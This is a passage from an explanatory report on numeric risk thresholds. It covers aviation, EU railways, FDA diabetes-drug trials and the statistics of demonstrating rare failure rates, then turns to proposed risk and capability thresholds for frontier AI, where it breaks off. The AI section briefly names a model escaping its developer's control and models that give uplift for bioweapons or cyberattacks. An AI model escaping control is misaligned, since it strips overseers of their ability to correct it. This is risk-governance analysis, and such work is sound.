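Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so how a failure is classified can matter more than how its probability is calculated. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, killing 346 people. Boeing had not classed an unintended activation as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would counteract it within seconds. As a result, the ban on single failures and the limit of one in a billion did not apply to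 it. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance follows that instruction.

The number also leaves out pilots' errors, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on them. It leaves out failures of the aircraft's structure and broken engine discs, which the FAA covers under other rules. It also leaves out mistakes in complex electronics and software. Nobody can test every possible state of these systems, so the FAA relies on disciplined development processes to prevent such mistakes.

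For these reasons, the FAA warns that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are aids for judging hazards that engineers can control statistically. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Concorde's own record

On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another airliner. A tyre burst, and a large piece of it struck the wing. A fuel tank ruptured, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the two engines on that side lost thrust. All 109 people on board and four on the ground died.

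Concorde had only one fatal crash. The airlines' Concordes flew about 240,000 hours, so the rate was 4.2 fatal crashes per million hours, about four times the baseline of one per million that British regulators had started from. But a rate estimated from a single crash is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 23 per million hours, which includes the baseline. A fleet with a true rate of one per million would have had about a 21% chance of at least one fatal crash in that many hours.

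It is also unclear which part of the threshold the crash should count against. It belongs to the 90% of accidents that the regulators did not attribute to systems if the debris on the runway was the cause, but to the systems' share if the cause was a design in which a burst tyre could puncture a tank and disable two engines. A fleet that just met the systems limit of 1 in 10 million would have had a 2.4% chance of such a crash.

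Earlier incidents are more informative than the Concorde crash. French investigators counted 57 burst or deflated tyres on Concordes before the accident, about one every 4,000 hours, and six of these had punctured a fuel tank. There was already direct evidence that one failure could spread to other systems, but engineers fitted tank liners and stronger tyres only after the crash.

### Why the FAA kept the values

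The FAA has kept the numbers used for Concorde because it considers aircraft systems in service still acceptably safe. It attributes that safety to fail-safe design and a combination of calculation and judgement.

This is a better reason than habit because it is based on results. Large airliners now have roughly one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours from all causes. System failures cause only some of these accidents, so airliners as a group probably meet the total of 1 in 10 million that the regulators derived for Concorde's systems.

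But the good record supports the method as a whole, and we can't tell from it how much the number contributed. An aircraft with 1,000 conditions, each at a hundredth of the limit, would have the same accident rate as one with ten conditions at the limit. The ban on single failures may be the main reason for the good record.

The accident rate has also fallen since the limit was set. If regulators repeated the calculation with today's rate and the same 10% share and 100 failure conditions, the limit would be 1 in 10 billion. The heart valve criteria and the British hip benchmark became stricter in this way as products improved. There is a case for keeping aviation's limit at 1 in a billion, since analysts already struggle to show that a system meets it, and a smaller number might only encourage more optimistic assumptions. On that reasoning, the figure is now a convention, no longer tied to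 the accident rate it came from.

### The same numbers on the railways

In 2009 the EU adopted a limit of one failure per billion operating hours for technical systems on railways. It applied where a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident and where neither an established code of practice nor a comparison with an existing system covered the hazard. The European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022) explains that "directly" means no effective barrier stands between the failure and the accident. It adds that the limit is a design target and that the equipment's performance in service may differ from it.

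The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added a second level:

- **1 in a billion per operating hour** for a failure that could lead directly to an accident affecting many people, with multiple deaths
- **1 in 10 million per operating hour** for a failure that could lead directly to an accident affecting very few people, with at least one death

The Commission also renamed these limits "harmonised design targets", to distinguish them from limits on the risk of operating a railway or of the railway as a whole. They apply to electrical and electronic systems, not to purely mechanical parts such as axles. As in aviation, manufacturers must control design faults through suitable quality processes as well as meet the probability target. A looser target is allowed if a separate barrier would prevent some of the accidents. For example, a barrier that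 works 99 times out of 100 could justify a target a hundred times looser.

The main purpose is mutual recognition. If equipment meets the target in one country, other countries generally cannot demand a stricter one. However, a country may set a stricter target through a formal national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety.

#### Whether the figure came from aviation

The two railway targets are the same as aviation's limits for catastrophic and hazardous failures. Jovicic (2017), in *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems*, writes for the agency that the targets correspond to current railway safety levels, which are similar to civil aviation's, but does not claim that railway engineers copied aviation's limits. The book chapter *Semi-Quantitative Risk Assessment of Technical Systems on European Railways* also calls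 the 2009 limit similar to civil aviation's.

Railway engineers may well have had aviation in mind, but neither the similarity of the numbers nor the agency's account shows that they took theirs from aviation. *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways* (Braband, 2007) proposed a common limit that the railway manufacturers' association had already agreed to, and justified it on technical, normative, economic and legal grounds. Railways also had comparable figures of their own, such as the limit of 2 dangerous failures per billion hours for the European Train Control System.

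#### A share without a total

British aviation regulators started from a total and divided it by an assumed number of conditions to get a target for each one. The EU railway rule also sets individual targets, one for each function, but it doesn't fix the total or the number of functions. According to Jovicic, railways are currently too complex and varied for anyone to define an overall limit that covers every contributor to safety. The European Railway Agency likewise considers it very difficult to connect the targets mathematically to the national reference values for passenger risk.

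Suppose that trains on the hypothetical 50 km line from the discussion of railway baselines average 60 km/h, and that each train depends on 100 functions that exactly meet the target of one dangerous failure per billion hours. If each failure kills ten people, the result is about 17 deaths per billion train-kilometres, six times the German passenger rate for 2017–2021. With ten functions it is 1.7, below the German rate. Real equipment probably does better, because many dangerous failures don't end in a catastrophe. Still, nobody can tell from the target alone whether a railway that meets it is safer than the existing one.

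For this reason, the agency advises checking large changes at the level of the whole railway. The consultancy EBP reached a similar view in *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems*, before the second target became law. EBP tried the proposed criteria on one Swiss and one German case and concluded that the criteria's full effect on European railway safety could not be foreseen.

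#### What the agency's review found

In 2018 the agency reviewed experience with the EU's method for assessing changes to railways, of which the design targets are one part. *Report on the return of Experience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018) describes a survey of 115 national authorities, certification bodies and independent assessors, of which 38 replied.

Railway companies treated only 2% to 5% of changes as "significant", the classification that triggers the formal assessment. Many classified changes as not significant to avoid the work and the cost of an independent assessor. The agency estimated that no more than 10% to 15% of train operators, track managers and maintenance companies applied the method correctly, though the share was probably much higher among manufacturers. Some companies did the assessment at the end of a project, when the design was fixed, and produced backdated "cosmetic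 documents" to satisfy the law.

The agency concluded that the method was effective when companies used it properly, and recommended training instead of a revision. That may be right, since most companies had had only a few years to learn the method. But the evidence that it worked came from the minority of companies that already understood risk assessment, and a rule that most companies avoid or misunderstand does little for safety. The survey also did not measure how often equipment designed to the targets fails.

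### How the figure has fared

Regulators in both industries have kept the figure. In aviation, half a century of service gives that decision some support. For railways, van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that the EU method deals with alterations and assumes the current situation is safe. Keeping a target that matches current practice is consistent with that assumption but does not test it.

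Airliners as a group have had good results in service, but Concorde flew too few hours to judge. No airline could confirm the limit for an individual condition by waiting for failures. For railway equipment, the published reviews lack the failure rates needed for a comparison.

Some of the worst accidents came from causes that the probability calculation had left out or misjudged. Damage from a burst tyre spread to Concorde's fuel tank and engines, a broken engine disc cut three supposedly independent hydraulic systems at once, and Boeing relied on pilots to correct a failure that they did not recognise in time. A stricter probability limit for each failure condition would probably have prevented none of these crashes, because in each case the engineers had made a wrong assumption about independence, severity or human behaviour.

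The railway targets have a similar gap, because a limit on how often safety equipment may fail cannot prevent an accident where the equipment is missing or switched off. At Santiago de Compostela in 2013, the driver entered a curve at more than twice the permitted speed on a stretch where no system would automatically slow the train. At Tempi in 2023, a stationmaster sent a passenger train onto the same track as an oncoming freight train, on a line where automatic protection was not working.

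## Showing that a new product meets its threshold

A product that has never failed may be very safe, or it may not have run for long. A threshold is useful only if someone can distinguish between these cases. For the strictest thresholds, telling them apart can take longer than the product will exist.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product runs for *n* hours without a failure. If it fails at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of that result is e^(−*rn*). A fairly unreliable product could still get through by luck, so engineers usually look for the highest rate that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, and therefore:

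**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is known as the rule of three, and it works for any exposure unit. A hundred flights without a crash show only that the crash rate is probably below 3 per 100 flights. Turned around, the rule gives the failure-free exposure that a threshold demands:

| Threshold per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units running nonstop |
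|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 to 13 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The figures in the last column are unreliable for products that wear out, because they rest on the assumption that a thousand units running for three hours each are as informative as one unit running for four months.

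These are also minimum figures. One failure during the test raises the required exposure by more than half, to about 4.7 divided by the threshold. A product that meets the threshold can still fail the test. If its true rate is half the threshold, it has only a 22% chance of running long enough without a failure, and at a tenth of the threshold the chance is 74%. That is why heart valve trials needed 800 valve-years, although 125 without an infection would have satisfied the rule of three.

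### How far a car would have to drive

In 2016 two RAND researchers applied this reasoning to automated cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their benchmarks for American drivers as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

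Stronger claims require far more driving. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take about 13 billion miles, by the approximation used for heart valves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone could not do it before the cars went on sale. At the time, the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles, according to Automotive Fleet.

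Bishop (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in most crashes, whether a person or a computer is driving, and a hundred cars could cover the roughly one million miles needed in a year. Later evidence largely supports this advice, since Waymo's record showed a clear result for injuries while its deaths were still too few to judge. But the threshold then applies to crashes instead of deaths, so someone has to argue that crashes in automated cars are about as deadly as other crashes.

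### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Software in an aircraft's flight controls may face a threshold a hundred times stricter than any that a car fleet could plausibly demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that complex software meets it. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without a failure:

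**probability of running another s hours without failure = t ÷ (t + s)**

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to test it for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one military-style command system, the average time between failures became 3.6 times as long while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the fix are weaker evidence that the product is reliable.

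Engineers can often replace a long test of a physical part with a shorter one under extra stress. A beam that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. Software has no clear equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, and correct results on similar inputs are weak evidence that it will handle those combinations.

Airliners have since built up a very good record with software in control, but that record took decades of flying and was not available when regulators approved the aircraft. This is consistent with the argument of Littlewood and Strigini, who said that nobody would know about such reliability until the product had been in service for a very long time, not that it was impossible. They also thought the target was reasonable, since a failure that rare would probably never occur in the lifetime of a whole fleet.

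### Borrowing evidence from older products

If testing the new product gives too little evidence, the record of older ones can supply more. Bayes' rule combines what someone believed before a test, called the *prior*, with the result. For failures at a constant rate, a convenient form of prior (a gamma distribution) works like the result of an earlier test:

**expected rate = (prior failures + new failures) ÷ (prior hours + new hours)**

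Suppose a new railway controller may have at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and it runs for 10,000 hours without one. From the test alone, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 per 10,000 hours, thirty times the threshold. One engineer considers the design unfamiliar and uses a weak, pessimistic prior. Another treats it as the latest in a family of controllers that have had two failures in a million hours.

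| | Unfamiliar design | Same as its predecessors |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 2 failures in 1 million hours |
| Expected failures per 100,000 hours, after the test | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of meeting the threshold, before the test | 1% | 99.95% |
| Probability of meeting the threshold, after the test | 10% | 99.95% |

The second engineer would approve the controller, but would have approved it without any test, because the conclusion comes entirely from the decision that the new controller belongs with the old ones. In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have believed it almost as strongly before the testing.

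If two products are alike, a record of two failures in a million hours for the older one is real evidence about the newer one, and ignoring it would waste money and delay a good product. But there is no accepted measure of how alike two programs are. A company's success with earlier projects doesn't guarantee that the next will meet its target. If all ten earlier projects met their targets and nothing else is known, the standard formula for the chance that the eleventh will too, (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it won't.

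A more realistic prior includes some doubt about similarity. Suppose the second engineer allows a 20% chance that the new controller is different. If a different controller's failure rate follows the first engineer's pessimistic prior, the failure-free test raises the probability of meeting the threshold from 80% to 98%. If a different controller instead fails once every 50,000 hours on average, twice the permitted rate, the probability rises only to 83%. A short test is therefore much more likely to detect a very dangerous product than one that is slightly too dangerous.

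If the threshold was also based on the predecessors' accident record, the controller can meet it almost entirely because of that record, like the hydrogen boiler judged by the death rate of gas appliances.

### Rosiglitazone and the doubts about diabetes drugs

Heart attacks and strokes are common among people with type 2 diabetes, so trials can count them directly. But before 2008, companies mainly had to show that a diabetes drug lowered blood sugar. Their trials were fairly short and enrolled relatively healthy patients. FDA (2018) counted only 40 cardiovascular events in the original application for saxagliptin, 38 in the one for liraglutide and 18 in the one for alogliptin.

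In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a popular drug sold as Avandia. According to NEJM Clinician, the trials had 28,000 patients, generally lasted six to twelve months, and recorded heart attacks in about 0.6% of patients. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect.

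With so few events, the method of analysis mattered. Of the 54 rosiglitazone trials in a larger set described in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, 15 had no events and another 21 had events in only one group. An analyst has to decide how to count such trials, and *Rosiglitazone*, a 2009 re-analysis, warns that these decisions can change the result substantially. Even so, analyses by the manufacturer and the FDA gave results in the same direction. In July 2007 an advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, and the FDA later restricted its use.

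The later results of RECORD, a trial designed to study the question, were more reassuring. Among 4,447 patients, the risk of cardiovascular hospitalisation or death was almost the same with rosiglitazone as with older drugs (ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16). In November 2013 the FDA lifted restrictions, saying the data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007 (quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). But *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that RECORD's ratio for heart attacks alone was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes the 43% increase, so RECORD did not rule it out.

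### The rule of 2008

In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), issued that December before RECORD had finished, the FDA asked the maker of every new type 2 diabetes drug to compare cardiovascular events between patients who took it and a control group. The *risk ratio* is the event rate among patients who took the drug divided by the rate in the control group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could generally sell the drug but had to show in a further trial that it was below 1.3.

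The control group's rate is the base rate here, and 1.3 is the margin. The trial measures both groups at the same time, so the comparison doesn't depend on old records of different patients, whereas the heart valve criteria did.

The number of events determines how narrow the interval is. With two equal groups, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 2 divided by the square root of the total number of events. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing:

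**events needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln margin)² ≈ 42 ÷ (ln margin)²**

This gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial of semaglutide, required at least 122 events, and the planners of TECOS, a trial of sitagliptin, expected about 611, according to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*.

| | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound must be below | 1.8 | 1.3 |
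| Events needed | 122 | 611 |
| Patient-years, if 3% have an event each year | 4,100 | 20,400 |
| Largest estimated increase that can pass | 26% | 11% |
| Chance of passing if the drug truly adds 10% to the risk | 78% | 54% |
| Chance of passing if it truly adds 30% | 44% | 2.5% |

A drug that passes the second test almost certainly adds less than 30% to the risk, but it may well add 10%. The FDA also said that an estimated increase of 50% would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8.

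The margin was partly a decision about cost. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel had thought an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable. By the same formula, a bound of 1.4 requires about 370 events and a bound of 1.2 about 1,260. To collect events faster, the FDA asked companies to include older patients and those with advanced disease, who were also likely to use the drugs. Even so, Hirshberg and Katz, in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, put the cost of these trials at hundreds of millions of dollars and warned that the spending could take money from research on a drug's other risks. Their concern is fair, although they worked for AstraZeneca, which had such a trial under way.

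### What the large trials found

By 2018, eight drugs had completed trials under the rule. None had shown an increase in the main cardiovascular outcome, and several reduced it. The table adds TECOS to the results that Davies, Drexel and colleagues (2022) compiled in *Cardiovascular outcomes trials*. The main outcome is cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, and in TECOS it also includes hospital stays for unstable angina.

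| Drug | Risk ratio, main outcome | 95% interval | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 1.00 | 0.89–1.12 | 27% more hospital stays for heart failure |
| Alogliptin | 0.96 | up to 1.16 | Possible increase in heart failure |
| Sitagliptin | 0.98 | 0.88–1.09 | No increase in heart failure |
| Empagliflozin | 0.86 | 0.74–0.99 | 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths |
| Canagliflozin | 0.86 | 0.75–0.97 | More amputations |
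| Liraglutide | 0.87 | 0.78–0.97 | 22% fewer cardiovascular deaths |
| Semaglutide | 0.74 | 0.58–0.95 | 39% fewer strokes |

The saxagliptin trial shows that a threshold for a chosen list of harms can miss others. The drug's ratio for the main outcome was exactly 1, which easily met the threshold, but more patients were hospitalized for heart failure (the interval for the increase was 7% to 51%). Heart failure was not among the three events counted. The FDA issued a heart failure warning for saxagliptin and alogliptin. Similarly, the main outcome for canagliflozin did not reveal the amputations. Researchers found both harms because the trials were large and recorded more kinds of harm than the threshold covered.

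The benefits were at least as surprising. Regulators had demanded the trials to rule out harm, but the FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide to reduce the risk of cardiovascular death, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. Early trials of empagliflozin and similar drugs showed better heart failure results, which led to a trial of a related drug, dapagliflozin, in heart failure patients with and without diabetes. Dapagliflozin cut the risk of worsening heart failure or cardiovascular death by 26%, according to *Sodium-glucose co-transporter 2 inhibitor therapy*. Regulators would probably have missed much of this under a cheaper rule that required companies to check only for signs of danger.

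### Whether the looser bound came too early

The staged design let patients use a drug while evidence for the tighter bound was still being collected. Empagliflozin shows the benefit of earlier access. In its trial, it prevented about 7 major events per 1,000 patients a year. If 100,000 similar patients had waited an extra year for it, about 700 of them would have had an event that the drug could have prevented.

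The drawback of staging is that a drug that truly adds 30% to the risk had a 44% chance of passing the first bound. If 100,000 patients with a 3% yearly risk took such a drug, it would cause about 900 extra events a year until the results of the second trial were available. Staging is therefore worthwhile if seriously harmful drugs are rare and the second trial is quick. The results suggest that such drugs were rare, although the FDA could not have known that in 2008.

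Approval can also weaken the second trial. Patients in the control group may start taking the new drug or something like it, which makes the two groups more alike and pushes the risk ratio towards 1. In an ordinary trial this hides a benefit, but in a safety trial it can help a harmful drug pass. Hirshberg and Katz cite a trial of the cholesterol drug fenofibrate in which 17% of the placebo group began other lipid treatments, compared with 8% of the fenofibrate group.

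The arrangement depended on a 2007 US law that let the FDA require trials after approval, so companies could not simply promise a trial and then not complete it. Unlike the EU's small-series limit for automated vehicles, the rule did not limit how many people could take a drug while its trial was under way. A cap would have reduced the harm from a bad drug, but it would also have kept some patients from getting a good one.

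### The end of the rule

The FDA asked its advisers in October 2018 whether to keep the requirement. They voted to continue the trials but improve them, according to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*. The FDA still withdrew the rule in March 2020. It explained in its draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), that no trial had found an increased risk of heart attacks or similar events, and that its advisers had stressed basing later trials on warning signs from each drug's development.

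The draft replaced the bounds with minimum amounts of exposure before approval:

- 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials
- 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two
- 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65, with some overlap allowed

Suppose the treated and control groups each have 4,000 patient-years of follow-up, and 1% of patients have a major cardiovascular event each year. There would be about 80 events in total, and a drug with an estimated risk ratio of 1 would have an upper bound of about 1.55. That meets the old bound for approval but is well above 1.3. For a harm that never appears in the 4,000 treated patient-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,300 patients a year.

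Better drugs also made placebo a less useful comparison, because being no worse than placebo is a low standard once doctors have something better to prescribe. *Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy* (McGuire, D’Alessio and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that compares Eli Lilly's drug tirzepatide with dulaglutide, which had already been shown to protect the heart. Several of the paper's authors were Eli Lilly employees.

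Of the three tests for a borrowed threshold, the rule did well on results in service and less well on the other two. The FDA dropped it after eleven years because the drugs kept passing. But the trials may have passed partly because the rule discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs, and that effect would not be visible in a list of completed trials. The results in service are unusually good evidence because the trials measured the same ratio that the rule limited, in thousands of patients. On the third test, the main new harms, heart failure and amputations, were not among the events counted toward the threshold.

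### When testing cannot reach the number

A few hundred events could show whether a diabetes drug met its threshold, but engineers have to rely on other kinds of evidence for a threshold such as one in a billion hours.

One approach is to design the system so that no single part has to meet such an extreme figure. Aviation's fail-safe rule does this by assuming that any component can fail. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline for nuclear plants that barred anyone from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure by running 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, the software alone would fail to provide it once in 10,000 years. With a second, software-free shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together once in 10 million years, if their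 failures are independent.

Component analysis calculates the reliability of the whole from the reliability of its parts. It works well for hardware that wears out in familiar ways, but any mistake the designer makes about how the parts interact carries over into the result. Running several programs written by separate teams helps less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. In experiments, the programs tended to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for every team.

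A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. Engineers have proved this for some substantial programs since 1993, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. Such a proof can't show that the specification describes the real aircraft or reactor correctly, so showing that the whole system meets its threshold still requires other evidence.

Monitoring in service provides the exposure that testing lacks, but slowly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need ten failure-free years to confirm a rate of 1 in 10 million hours, and a thousand years for 1 in a billion. Watching for lesser failures that could lead to a disaster is more practical. This works only if somebody acts on them in time, which did not happen with Concorde's burst tyres.

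## Numeric risk thresholds proposed for AI

Regulators have adopted risk limits for airliners, trains and drugs, but not for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might escape its developer's control. Researchers have suggested some figures, mostly as examples, while legislators have tended to specify how bad a disaster would have to be but not how likely.

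### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Much of the discussion goes back to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which contrasts risk thresholds, of the kind other industries use, with *capability thresholds*. A capability threshold specifies a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, but not how likely harm is. For example, "The model can guide a novice through making a pathogen" would be a capability threshold, and "The model adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people" a risk threshold.

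A model's capability is only part of its risk. If only a few vetted laboratories can use a very capable model, it may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. Before release, a developer can test a model's capabilities but can only estimate how many attacks it will be used in.

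Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the risk anyway. A company can compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and divide its safety budget accordingly. If it commits to a limit in advance, it can't as easily decide later that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A limit on risk also leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

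The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about likely attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily skew the overall estimate.

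Another objection is that AI resembles electricity, and nobody expects a power company to be responsible for everything people do with electricity. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator would have to say which effects count toward the limit. They think a limit is easiest to justify where a single event could cause large-scale harm and the developer supplies users directly.

Their proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds:

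1. Choose an acceptable level of risk.
2. Model the ways in which the AI system could lead to the harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the modelled risk would exceed the limit.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit.

Under this proposal, risk estimates would for now inform these decisions but not determine them. The procedure is somewhat like aviation's, in which the maker of a landing gear works to a limit derived from the accident rate of whole aircraft. If an AI developer sets a capability threshold without first setting a risk threshold, no one can tell how much risk the capability threshold allows.

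### What the companies use

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks based on capability thresholds, and that is still the usual approach. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes current thresholds as using capability as a proxy for risk. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found the definitions largely qualitative or based on capabilities. It gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which describes a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

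OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer to a risk threshold than the term "capability threshold" suggests. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if it has a "plausible" way of causing harm on that scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that "plausible" implies only a probability above zero. The paper gave OpenAI 9% for its risk-modelling method and 0% for a quantitative risk tolerance.

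### Numbers that researchers have suggested

Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight but don't propose a number for AI. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. Copying works fairly well for individual risk, where many regulators use 1 in a million per year, but badly for disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator's threshold could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which of these limits it copied.

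Anyone setting a numeric threshold also has to decide which hazards and what period it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single one of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is close to their sum. An AI threshold for biological attacks alone should likewise be stricter than one for every kind of attack. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit a company's business cycle, but a terrorist group might need several years to build a weapon with a model's help.

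For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, the proposed thresholds would limit the increase that a model causes. The baseline for that increase is unclear. It could be a world without AI or one that already has competitors' models. Suppose each company may raise the chance of a major attack by up to two percentage points over what existing models allow. Ten successive models could each add one point and pass, raising the chance by ten points in total. The chain of comparisons that brought some hip implants to market had the same weakness.

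#### Ten per cent a year

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a complete threshold, which is no more than a 10% chance per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The paper borrows the practice of stating risk as a probability per unit of time from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It offers the 10% only as an illustration and does not derive it.

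They would then translate the tolerance into two measurable thresholds, one for the model's abilities, such as its score on hacking tasks, and one for its safeguards, such as how often they block a harmful request. The tolerance and the ability threshold together determine how good the safeguards must be.

For comparison, Campos and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 plane-years. The AI figure of 10% a year looks far laxer because the aviation limit covers only one of an assumed 100 failure conditions and applies to a single aircraft in continuous flight. If the world's airliners fly 70 million hours a year, one failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance each year of causing an accident somewhere in the world, which is close to the figure for AI.

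The suggested AI threshold leaves unclear which comparison is right, because "a large language model" could mean each model or all of them together. If ten models each had an independent 10% annual risk, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 65%. "Damage" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean damage to one substation or to a national grid.

#### Tiers of expected harm

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on a meeting of experts at Oxford who wanted companies to sort AI systems into tiers by *expected harm*, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up. Each tier would have its own required safeguards. They illustrate the idea with two levels of risk:

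- An 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm or a 1% chance of a serious one might be acceptable.
- A 95% chance of the insignificant harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might be unacceptable.

The thresholds are modelled on the risk matrix used in nuclear power and aviation, but the percentages are invented and have no exposure unit. Such numbers are hard to pick casually. The four percentages fit a single limit on expected harm only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. That ratio is far too small if the insignificant harm is a website going down for an hour and the serious one is a hundred deaths.

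Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are the best place to start, because organisations already report incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. For harms that are harder to quantify, they would use scenarios, and capability thresholds only where scenarios also fail. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also bases its misuse thresholds on expected harm, but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

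#### The Berkeley recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written at the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) measure how much a model helps an attacker rather than estimating how often a biological attack would happen. They cite one study of laboratory accidents that put the interval between resulting pandemics at anywhere from 560 to 13,000 years, and other researchers contested even that range.

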